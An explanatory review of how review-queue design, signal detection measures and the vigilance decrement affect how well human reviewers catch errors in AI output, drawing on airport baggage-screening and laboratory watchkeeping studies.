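# Review queue design and reviewer vigilance in large-scale AI oversight

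## Review queues and the measures of a reviewer's accuracy

A review queue is a stream of items waiting for a person to accept, reject, label or compare. Airports run such queues for baggage X-rays, hospitals for screening images and software teams for code changes. Companies that build or use AI run them for model output, such as an AI agent's proposed action, a conversation that a filter has flagged, or a pair of answers that will be used to train a model. The reviewer's job is to catch what is wrong and let the rest through.

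Review queues build up because AI systems produce text faster than people can check it. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, a comment piece that draws on a panel of industry speakers, Tate and Yang write that a plausible 50-page report takes 15 to 30 minutes to generate but hours to check and repair. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go", they write. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes, as the EU's data protection supervisor has warned (EDPS, 2025). How much a reviewer helps depends on how many errors they catch, and the design of the queue affects that number.

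Much of the evidence on queue design comes from older work on watchkeeping, baggage screening and medical image reading. Research on people overseeing AI is newer, and according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of the empirical work consists of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. The two literatures share a set of measures, so their results can be compared.

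### An item's path through the queue

For example, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software for a developer) might produce a command that would delete a folder. A filter, in this case a set of permission rules, lets harmless commands such as listing files run without review but holds this one back. The tool then shows the developer an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse the agent's next action. The developer decides, and the tool records the answer. Nobody has much control over the order of the prompts because they arrive as the agent works. Each one interrupts whatever the developer was doing.

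Reviewing flagged chat transcripts takes longer. A classifier scores each conversation for signs of misuse and sends those that score above a threshold to a team of reviewers. The queue may put the oldest or the highest-scoring transcripts first. A reviewer opens a transcript, perhaps with the suspicious passage highlighted, then decides whether it breaks the rules and records the decision. That decision may lead to an account suspension or serve as training data for the next classifier.

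Pairs of answers may enter a review queue without anyone suspecting a problem with them. A model writes two answers to one question, and software samples the pair from a large pool and places one answer on the left and one on the right. A rater then picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the stored choices to train a model on people's judgments of its outputs.

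Whoever runs the queue makes several choices. Batch size is the number of items a reviewer gets at once. Order is the sequence within the batch, and priority is the rule for which items a reviewer sees first, or at all. Session length is how long a reviewer works before a break or a change of task. Frequency of interruption is how often the system interrupts a reviewer, or waits for one, to get a decision.

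A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what the display shows. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. They name three conditions for monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, and the person must notice them and interpret them correctly. An approval prompt that shows the command "run cleanup script" without the script's contents doesn't meet the first condition, however closely the developer reads it. Knowledge affects interpretation, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the overseer is usually either an expert in the subject or someone trained in how AI systems fail.

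### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Every accept-or-reject judgment has one of four outcomes. If the item contains an error, the reviewer either flags it (a hit) or passes it (a miss). If the item is sound, the reviewer either flags it (a false alarm) or passes it (a correct rejection). The last is called a "rejection" because the reviewer has rejected the idea that an error is present.

The hit rate, H, is the share of errors shown to a reviewer that the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Prevalence is the share of items in the queue that contain an error. Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that are correct, and it depends on prevalence as well as on the reviewer.

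H and F rise or fall together as a reviewer becomes more or less ready to flag. A reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%, but has not distinguished faulty items from sound ones. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the 1950s, separates the ability to make that distinction from the readiness to flag. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amounts for sound and faulty items form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for faulty items centred on a larger amount. The reviewer sets a cut-off and flags every item with more evidence than that.

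Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the reviewer demands more evidence before flagging, a negative c less. Both follow from H and F:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64.

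Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows that two people with equally good memory can differ in percent correct. In one example, they take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. The first has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16, for 84% correct. The second has rates of 0.98 and 0.50, for 74% correct. Both have a d' of 2.0, and only their criterion differs (0 for the first, −1 for the second). Wixted adds that a test must include both old and new faces, because a person who recognises all 25 old faces may have an excellent memory or may say "yes" to every face.

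The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z has no finite value there. The usual correction replaces a rate of 1 on N items with 1 − 0.5/N. A reviewer who catches 25 errors out of 25 gets a hit rate of 0.98, and one who catches four out of four gets 0.875, so small tests give rough estimates.

### A queue of 10,000 outputs

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, of which 1%, or 100, are wrong. With a hit rate H of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate F of 0.05, the reviewer catches 80 errors, misses 20 and raises 495 false alarms among the 9,900 sound outputs. Sensitivity is about 2.49 and the criterion about 0.40. Precision is only 14%, so about six in seven flags are false, even though the reviewer is rather good at telling wrong outputs from sound ones. If prevalence were 10%, the same H and F would give a precision of 64%.

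Now let the hit rate drop to 0.60. Several different changes in the reviewer could produce that drop.

| Reviewer | H | F | Errors caught | False alarms | Outputs approved | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.050 | 80 | 495 | 9,425 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Same sensitivity, higher criterion | 0.60 | 0.013 | 60 | 126 | 9,814 | 2.49 | 0.99 |
| Same false alarm rate | 0.60 | 0.050 | 60 | 495 | 9,445 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
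| Same criterion, lower sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.145 | 60 | 1,439 | 8,501 | 1.31 | 0.40 |

A manager needs the false alarm rate as well as the hit rate to tell these cases apart. If sensitivity is still 2.49, the reviewer can distinguish errors from sound work as well as before but has become less willing to flag. About 126 false alarms remain, and instructions or incentives might bring the criterion back down. If the criterion has stayed at 0.40 and sensitivity has dropped to 1.31, the reviewer wastes far more effort on sound items than in the first case and catches no more errors. Asking this reviewer to flag more would recover some hits but add still more false alarms, so a rest, better tools or a clearer display would be a more natural remedy to try. A study that reports only hit rates therefore cannot show why they declined.

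Overall accuracy is misleading here, because someone who approved every output without reading it would score 99%. The reviewer at the start judges 94.9% of the outputs correctly. Raising the criterion increases that figure to 98.3% but doubles the missed errors from 20 to 40.

In a live queue the misses are also hard to find. The reviewer described at the start approves 9,425 outputs, and 20 of them are wrong. An auditor who carefully rechecked 500 of those approvals, chosen at random, would expect to find about one missed error. This is the practical reason for mixing in planted errors, which are known in advance.

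### Unequal spreads, and choices between two answers

The formula for d' assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Often they are not. Errors range from glaring to barely visible, so the evidence from faulty items can spread more widely than the evidence from sound ones. The measure da allows for this with a ratio s, the standard deviation for sound items divided by the standard deviation for faulty items:

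da = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

When s is 1, da equals d'.

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested d' and da on 31 professional airport screeners. The screeners judged 128 images, half of them containing a prohibited item. In some blocks they decided as they would at work, and in others they were to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The analysis excluded ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour. For the other 21, the hit rate on items familiar from training rose from 0.79 to 0.90 and the false alarm rate from 0.09 to 0.25. Their performance fell from 2.25 to 2.01 when measured by d', but barely changed when measured by da with s set at 0.6 (2.03 and 2.08). In a second experiment, confidence ratings from 124 screeners gave an average s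 of 0.54. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting da alongside d', but caution that s may differ between tasks and may move towards 1 when detection is poor.

The choice can change the conclusion. If s were 0.6 in the queue of 10,000, raising the criterion until the hit rate fell to 0.60 would leave about 43 false alarms instead of 126. Anyone computing d' from those figures would get 2.88 and wrongly conclude that the reviewer had improved. Baggage data cannot establish the value of s for people who check AI output.

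A rater who must choose between two answers picks whichever seems better, without needing a cut-off for flagging. Wixted therefore regards the percentage of correct choices as an acceptable measure for such tasks. Raters can still be biased towards one position, however. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study in which people and language models tried to tell human-written from AI-written responses, used c to measure this bias and found a value of −0.72 in one task. Swapping the positions at random keeps the bias from favouring either model, but the bias still adds noise to the labels.

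### Signal detection in studies of AI oversight

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) made the case for applying this framework to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer reliably detects errors, and that task, system and personal factors can affect sensitivity, response bias (the criterion) or both. They extend the framework from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, for which the overseer must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can tell which flags are hits.

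Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled about 41,800 judgments from ten datasets on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and rearrest. They looked at what people did when their own first answer differed from the AI's. People kept their correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit. If a hit instead means rejecting wrong advice, their figures give a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.66, for a d' of roughly 0.43. The reviewer in the queue of 10,000 had the same hit rate but a d' of 2.49. The people in these datasets mostly stuck to their first opinion and had little ability to tell good advice from bad. The figures leave out every case in which the person and the AI made the same mistake.

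Catch rates can be much lower than 80% when reviewers see the AI's draft first. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from PC Med Project, summarises a simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, both omissions and factual mistakes. Hit rates for people reviewing AI output are still uncommon. But each physician saw only four faulty drafts, and the 22% prevalence was far above that of most working queues. Without a false alarm rate, we also cannot separate the physicians' ability to detect errors from their willingness to flag them.

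An interface can also shift the criterion without anyone noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a stated theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups, but recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 on their own and by 0.34 with an explanation, so people needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Expertise improved d' but did not protect against the shift. Participants were detecting themes rather than AI errors, so the study is only indirect evidence about error-catching.

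In many queues the reviewer comes after a classifier, and a single fixed criterion is then the wrong goal. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives the best policy for a person in that position, which is to flag more readily when the system has raised an alert and less readily when it has not. A reviewer of flagged transcripts who also spot-checks unflagged ones should therefore have two hit rates, and pooling them would hide the difference.

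AI systems now do some of the reviewing, and the same measures apply to them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit recommendations that were either correct or contained a planted error. They varied how detailed an account of the work came with each recommendation and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the option it described. The models caught 99.3% of the errors when given no account and 100% when given the most detailed one. But as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling the evidence cut such rejections sharply but did not eliminate them. That model would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of planted errors. The study does not show that people react to detailed accounts in the same way, but a test of human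 reviewers also needs to include correct recommendations, because otherwise it cannot measure wrongful rejections.

### Approval rates and review times

Queue software records two numbers without any effort: how often reviewers approve and how long they take. Both are tempting stand-ins for accuracy.

An approval rate counts both correct approvals and missed errors. The reviewer at the start of the example approves 94.25% of outputs and catches 80 errors. A reviewer who flagged 575 outputs at random would have the same approval rate but catch about six. A rise in approvals may mean that the AI has improved, that the reviewer's criterion for flagging has risen, or that the reviewer has stopped reading. Research on reliance addresses this by recording whether the AI was right each time its advice was accepted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect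 advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In a review queue, these are misses and false alarms, and identifying them requires knowing whether each output is correct.

The time a reviewer spends on a decision is a weak measure of accuracy. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people with a bare recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision and people with the exploration tools took 48.5, with no significant difference in accuracy. The airport screeners who had to recognise every object spent 11.2 seconds on harmless bags they rightly passed, up from 6.8. They caught more weapons but also stopped more harmless bags, and da stayed level, so the extra time went with a lower criterion rather than better discrimination. A very short time can still show that a reviewer didn't read the material, since nobody reads a 50-page report in ten seconds. Longer times are harder to interpret because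 a slow reviewer may be careful, confused or distracted.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

A hit rate covers only the errors that a reviewer sees. For the system as a whole, what counts is

share of all errors caught = share of errors that reach a reviewer × the reviewer's hit rate

If a filter passes on 70% of the rule-breaking transcripts and reviewers catch 80% of those, the system catches 56%. Raising the reviewers' hit rate to 90% would bring the total to 63%, while raising the filter's share to 90% would bring it to 72% if the hit rate stayed at 80%. It might not, because a filter that passes on more violations usually passes on more compliant transcripts too, which changes the length of the queue and the prevalence of violations in it. The calculation also requires a hit rate measured on the violations that reach reviewers. Filters tend to pass on the conspicuous ones, so that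 rate is a poor guide to how well reviewers would catch the subtle violations the filter missed.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) applies the same arithmetic in a simulation of the US food assistance programme. The AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect and people correct 80% of those flagged, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. If the AI flags only 60%, the corrected share falls to 48%, and 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target through AI-led review alone. If it flags every detectable error, the corrected share is 80% and 21 jurisdictions reach the target. Adding ordinary human review of unflagged cases raises those counts to 25 and 27, because reviewers can catch errors the AI missed. Flagged cases are not reviewed again in this design, so an error remains if the person handling the flag fails to correct it.

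## How detection changes during a session, and what breaks do

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors at the start of a session may catch fewer an hour later, even if the errors are no harder to see. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection as a person keeps watching for infrequent signals. Hundreds of laboratory studies have reproduced it, mostly with tasks that differ from a review queue in important ways. Airport baggage screening is more like a review queue, and the effect there is considerably milder.

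### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British radar observers hunting submarines from aircraft missed more signals the longer they stayed on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his experiment, published in 1948, people watched a 6-inch pointer move around a plain white face, one step a second, and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Between 0.7% and 1% of the pointer's movements were therefore double jumps, close to the prevalence in the previous section's queue of 10,000 outputs.

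The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes people who kept watch for either one or two hours. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Others worked two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour break, which fully restored their detection.

Mackworth also had one group watch the clock while waiting for a telephone message. According to Shalev, this extra duty lowered detection overall, but detection rose sharply after the call, which came after an hour and urged people to try harder. Since the call was both an interruption and an encouragement, the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft and were warned to expect more signals when it entered a "danger zone", but the warning had no effect.

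Teichner's 1974 review, which the National Academies cite, found that detection stops declining 20 to 35 minutes into a watch, and that at least half of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes. Under demanding conditions, the decline can begin within a few minutes. If reviewing AI output resembles clock-watching tasks, a test given in the first ten minutes of a shift will overstate the hit rate for the rest of it.

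### Sensitivity or criterion

Almost as soon as researchers applied signal detection theory to watchkeeping, they disagreed about whether detection declines because sensitivity (d') falls or because observers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time on task to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in d'. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, traces the dispute from there. By 1977 Swets had concluded that a stricter criterion explained at least part of nearly every decline and often all of it. Where d' fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

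In a 1979 experiment, Parasuraman investigated when sensitivity declines. Participants listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise, a simultaneous task because each sound contains everything the listener needs. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, a successive task because they had to compare each tone with a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, but sensitivity (d') declined only for the successive task at the fast rate.

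In 1995, See and colleagues tested that pattern on a larger scale, in a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992 with 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by a measure of the variability in scores. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, a much more general loss than Swets or Parasuraman had described.

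See and colleagues also separated sensory tasks, such as spotting a brighter flash, from cognitive ones that use letters or digits. The effect of pace depended on both this distinction and whether the task was successive or simultaneous. As the pace rose from the slowest rates to the fastest, around 60 events a minute, the predicted loss rose from near zero to about 1.0 in successive sensory tasks and to about 0.5 in simultaneous cognitive tasks. In the other two combinations, the predicted loss fell modestly as the pace rose.

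Checking an AI summary against a source document on the same screen is probably closest to a simultaneous cognitive task. Reviewers read far fewer than 60 summaries a minute, so the regression gives little reason to expect a large loss of sensitivity at that pace, although this is a long extrapolation from tasks that used letters and digits. Judging a transcript against a memorised policy is more like a successive cognitive task, and the regression does not predict that slowing down would help with those.

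Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity when false alarms are already close to zero. If a reviewer's true d' stays at 3.5 but their criterion rises enough to lower their hit rate from 0.80 to 0.60, their false alarm rate also falls, from about 0.4% to 0.06%. With only 100 sound items in each period, the reviewer will probably raise no false alarms in either. The usual correction for zero counts then sets the false alarm rate at 0.5% in both periods, and measured d' falls from 3.42 to 2.83.

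To test the idea, they asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group also saw lures, words for animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms than words for everyday objects did. Sensitivity seemed to decline when all the words were scored together, but when only targets and lures were scored, the criterion changed and sensitivity did not. Fraulini and colleagues objected to both the theory and the method in 2017. *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them in part, accepting that some measured losses are artefacts but finding it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss altogether.

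### Explanations for the decline

Researchers have proposed many mechanisms, and most of them belong to one of four families.

| Explanation | What changes during the session | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Sustained effort uses up mental capacity | Sensitivity falls, fastest in hard or fast tasks, and rest restores it |
| Underload | Monotony lets attention fade | Slow, uneventful tasks suffer most, and added stimulation helps |
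| Shifting criterion | Observers learn how rare signals are | Hits and false alarms fall together, less so if observers start with accurate expectations |
| Lapses of attention | The mind leaves the task for short periods | People sometimes miss even obvious signals |

People find vigilance tasks tedious but also demanding, and give them high scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental workload. Grier (2003) contrasts these scores with the traditional view that underload, or too little mental demand, causes detection to decline. Warm, Dember and Hancock called underload a myth in 1996 (quoted in Gawron's *The Watching*, 2019). High workload scores do not prove the resource depletion theory, though, in which detection declines because mental capacity runs out. On a rival account, capacity stays constant and people gradually let it drift to other thoughts. *A Computational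 Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement*, a conference paper from August 2025, describes resource depletion as the most popular theory but calls it a vague model at best.

Expectations explain a good part of the criterion shift. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found that observers began by reporting more signals than there were, then brought their reports into line with the true rate. Training can create this initial mismatch, because trainees usually see many signals in a short time and expect the same at work. According to Gawron, showing trainees fewer signals reduced the later decline. She also describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis, in which a strict observer reports few signals, concludes from this that signals are rare, and becomes stricter.

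Peter Hancock, one of the critics of underload, has also argued that the decrement arises partly because the task is imposed on the observer. In the laboratory, someone else chooses the display, the pace and the stopping time, and the observer can only keep watching. If he is right, designing monitoring work differently might avoid some of the decline, and giving observers control over pace and stopping should help. Screeners in one of the baggage studies below could choose when to stop, though the study was not designed to test Hancock's claim.

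### Separating lapses from poor discrimination

Hit and false alarm rates are only two numbers, too few to estimate sensitivity, criterion and lapses separately. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, addressed this by varying the strength of the signal. If a reviewer sees errors that range from barely visible to glaring, the share flagged rises along an S-shaped curve as the errors become more obvious. A stricter criterion shifts the curve towards the glaring end, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its ceiling, because an inattentive reviewer misses even glaring errors.

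Comparing the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults, McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes. Later studies have found less support for the sensitivity loss. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied the method to data from 553 people and found support only for the stricter criterion and the lapses. An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, reports decisive evidence for lapses and strong evidence for a stricter criterion, but only anecdotal evidence for lost sensitivity. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, likewise attributes most of the decline to the criterion and lapses.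 *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, which used pairs of small dots at varying distances, adds that people who have stopped attending become less likely to guess that a signal is present.

These experiments all used simple visual material. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, describes a task closer to judging content. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit readings and judged whether they came from a normal or an abnormal source. The two sources overlapped, so participants had to estimate an average. Signals made up 20% of the trials. In the model, a person on each trial either compared the estimate with a cut-off or had lapsed and was guessing.

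Between the first and last four minutes, lapses became more common and guesses of "signal" became rarer. But the random error in people's estimates fell, so they judged slightly better when they were attending. These changes partly cancelled out and had only modest effects on observed responses. Some earlier studies of cognitive monitoring had shown a decline, some no change and a few an improvement. The experiment by Gyles and colleagues suggests that these results conflicted partly because several opposing changes can produce a nearly flat hit rate. But its participants had only a second and a half per item, far less than anyone needs to check a paragraph.

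### Reviewers who set their own pace

Mackworth's double jump was over in a second, so anyone who looked away at that moment missed it. In a self-paced queue, the item stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so a reviewer who daydreams for ten seconds loses that time but can still catch the error. Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that detections do not decline over time when signals remain in view.

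*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) lists further differences between the classic tasks and baggage screening. Screeners must declare every bag safe or suspect, whereas observers in a typical vigilance task respond only when they notice a signal. Screeners also search cluttered images for objects of many shapes, some of which, such as liquids, appear often. A queue of AI outputs has most of these features.

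Self-pacing also lets people rest between items. The National Academies describe experiments by Scerbo and colleagues in which detection was worse when events came at irregular intervals, because observers had to watch continuously instead of relaxing briefly between events. A reviewer who opens the next item when ready can rest at least as freely as observers who saw events at regular intervals, unless the reviewer has to meet a quota or keep up with a growing backlog.

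Having to decide on every item doesn't prevent lapses, however. A reviewer can press "approve" while thinking about something else, and in a queue where nearly everything is sound, approval is the natural guess. A pause while the reviewer daydreams is harmless, but approving a faulty item without paying attention lets the error through. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI agents, participants similarly described staying active in an exchange with an agent without thinking about its content. Some chose to engage less when a task didn't seem worth the effort, and others didn't notice at the time that their oversight had slackened.

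A person who watches an agent's actions scroll past, and must step in if one looks wrong, faces brief signals at a pace the agent sets, much as in laboratory vigilance tasks. The decrement found in those tasks is a better guide to this job than to a queue in which the agent stops and waits. The amount on display may also matter. In an experiment by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 48 men monitored a display with 4, 8 or 16 targets for two hours, with ten critical signals in each half-hour. Those with 16 targets took progressively longer to detect signals, mainly because very slow responses became more common, while those with 4 or 8 showed no decline.

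### Baggage screening and the 20-minute rule

European law limits how long airport screeners may review X-ray images of cabin bags without a break. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998, they "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" (quoted in *Science & Security*, 2018, from CASRA, a Swiss centre for aviation security research). They must then stop reviewing images for at least ten minutes. At a checkpoint, they usually spend this interval on other duties, such as searching bags by hand or helping passengers prepare their luggage.

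The limit matches the timing in Teichner's review fairly closely, and Buser reports that, according to an airport security expert, it probably comes from laboratory vigilance research. Direct evidence on screeners was scarce. Airports began to want more evidence when some moved screening to quiet rooms away from the checkpoint, because screeners then lost time walking back and forth at every rotation.

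Meuter and Lacherez (2016) supplied the first field data, from sessions of up to 30 minutes at an international airport. The airport used threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, so the researchers knew which of these threats screeners had missed. The hit rate fell by 2 percentage points with time on task, but only in sessions where the screener handled more than 5.4 images a minute. CASRA adds that under high workload the fall appeared after ten minutes and grew steeper. Meuter and Lacherez could not measure false alarms, so the cause might have been lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. They divided sessions into busy and quiet ones at the median workload, which was 5.4 images a minute, and did not find that performance breaks down at that speed.

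In a 2007 laboratory study, Ghylin and colleagues found that hits, false alarms and response times all fell between the first and fourth hour of screening, while their measure of sensitivity did not. Buser points out that they did not report whether performance changed within each hour, the period the 20-minute rule applies to.

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger filled that gap in 2020 with 71 professional screeners. Each took a one-hour test twice, three to five weeks apart, once with threats in 12.5% of images and once with threats in 50%. About half the screeners worked without breaks, while the others took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, as the regulation requires. The researchers divided the test into 12 five-minute blocks and scored the first 24 images of each, so that fast and slow screeners were judged on the same images. Screeners had at most 12 seconds per image, so they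 viewed at least five a minute.

Sensitivity, measured as da, did not fall in either group. It rose slightly from the first 20 minutes to the second, perhaps because people needed to warm up. Over the same period, the criterion shifted so that screeners became readier to flag when threats were common and less ready when threats were rarer. It then stayed stable. Screeners were told the prevalence beforehand but adjusted fully only after experiencing it.

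Breaks made no difference to hits, false alarms, sensitivity or criterion, but screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress (1.7 on a five-point scale, against 1.4 for those who took breaks). CASRA cautions that the screeners knew they were taking a test and all came from one airport, and that one uninterrupted hour in a quiet room is easier to manage than several such hours a day for months.

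A field study by Buser, Schwaninger, Sauer and Sterchi (2023) then addressed some of these doubts. For four months, 22 screeners at an international airport could work for up to 60 minutes at a time in a remote screening room and stop sooner if they felt tired. A control group of 19 kept to the 20-minute rule. The analysis of time on task covered 1,170 sessions by the first group, with about 250,000 bags and more than 6,000 TIP images.

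The hit rate averaged over all workload levels did not decline by a statistically significant amount. It fell with time on task when the workload was high and stayed stable when the workload was average or low. (The thesis prints the coefficient for this interaction with a positive sign, which would mean the reverse, but its abstract and discussion both describe a fall under high load.) Screeners at every workload level became slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as the session went on.

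These figures imply an average pace of roughly six images a minute. That is above the level Meuter and Lacherez classed as high, yet the hit rate at average load was stable. There doesn't seem to be a fixed number of items per minute at which detection starts to decline, and the threshold may depend on the room, the equipment and the staff.

Buser and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory that Rubinstein proposed in 2020. According to this theory, tired or busy screeners can still tell threats from harmless objects as well as before, but they actively save effort by deciding faster and flagging less, so they miss more threats. The laboratory experiment fairly directly supports the claim that this ability does not decline. The field data support it less directly, because the share of bags a screener rejects only roughly approximates a false alarm rate.

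The freedom to stop early also complicates the result, because screeners who felt their concentration slipping could leave. The later minutes of long sessions therefore came disproportionately from people who still felt fresh, which would hide some of the decline that a compulsory hour might produce. The study is still a fair test of the policy for an employer who plans to let screeners stop early.

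The screeners could choose when to stop, and their average session lasted about 35 minutes. In a closing survey, 15 of them put the ideal length at 32 minutes on average and said that continuing became difficult after about 39. The screeners reported no more distress or worry than the control group and were more engaged, which may be because they controlled when to stop or because they received attention as trial participants. Differences between screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in hit rates, while time on task, workload, time of day and days since the start of the study together explained 1.8%.

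Buser concludes that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. The evidence supports relaxing the 20-minute rule somewhat for remote screening at a moderate pace. It gives less support for longer sessions at a busy checkpoint, where Meuter and Lacherez found that detection declined well before 20 minutes had passed.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks improved performance in early laboratory experiments. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment by Jenkins (1958) in which people watched a clock-like device and responded to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer targets and responded more slowly over time. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. In the same year, McCormack found that a pause after 40 minutes made responses faster again, and that a longer pause helped more.

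Studies of X-ray screening have not reproduced these gains. Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) compared several break schedules among students inspecting X-ray images and found no difference in performance. Buser and colleagues also found no difference in their experiment with 71 professionals. One explanation is that breaks can only restore performance that has declined, and the professionals who worked straight through showed no decline. Neither result shows that breaks are useless under heavy load, where the field studies did find a decline.

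What a person does during a break may also matter, and theories disagree about what helps. If the work depletes mental resources, people need rest, and switching to another demanding task should help little. Ariga and Lleras proposed in 2011 that people instead lose focus on the task's goal. Rare, brief diversions would then be enough, because they make people set the goal aside and return to it. If so, a change of task could work as well as rest.

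The baggage studies do not isolate the effect of changing tasks. Rotation under the EU rule combines a change of task with physical movement and time away from the screen, and the laboratory experiment compared breaks with no breaks, not with other duties. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends several safeguards: rotating people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of one task, and sharing long-running oversight among several people in shifts. These proposals are reasonable, but the paper does not report a trial of their effect on error detection.

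### Length and pace when the items are AI outputs

None of the experiments and field studies above measured how well people catch errors in AI output as a session goes on. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* calls work design an overlooked dimension of AI oversight, and session length is a clear example. Anyone scheduling people to review AI output has to rely on baggage-screening research and decide how far it applies.

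It holds best for short items that a reviewer judges every few seconds, such as images, brief replies or single commands. For these, 30 to 40 minutes is a defensible first guess at session length, if the pace is moderate and reviewers can stop sooner. Pace deserves at least as much attention as session length. Shortening sessions to 20 minutes but raising the quota to make up the lost output may lead to more missed errors, since both field studies found a decline only when the workload was high. Time pressure also changes what people try to do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, for example, participants put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output.

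A 2-point fall in hit rate would add only two misses among the 100 errors in the example queue of 10,000 outputs. Even if every session showed such a fall, choosing and training reviewers well might improve detection more than changing the timetable, given how much screeners differed from one another. Breaks are still worth having for the reviewers' sake, because screeners without them felt worse after a single hour, and nobody has shown how a year of such hours would affect reviewers.

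The screening results may not apply to long items such as transcripts. At three minutes per transcript and 1% prevalence, a reviewer meets one real violation about every five hours, and most sessions contain none. The criterion shift that screeners completed within 40 minutes, over a few hundred images, might take a transcript reviewer several days. Reading also involves tasks that inspecting X-ray images does not, such as following an argument or remembering what a document said ten pages earlier. Fatigue could plausibly reduce sensitivity in this work, and the screening data cannot rule that out.

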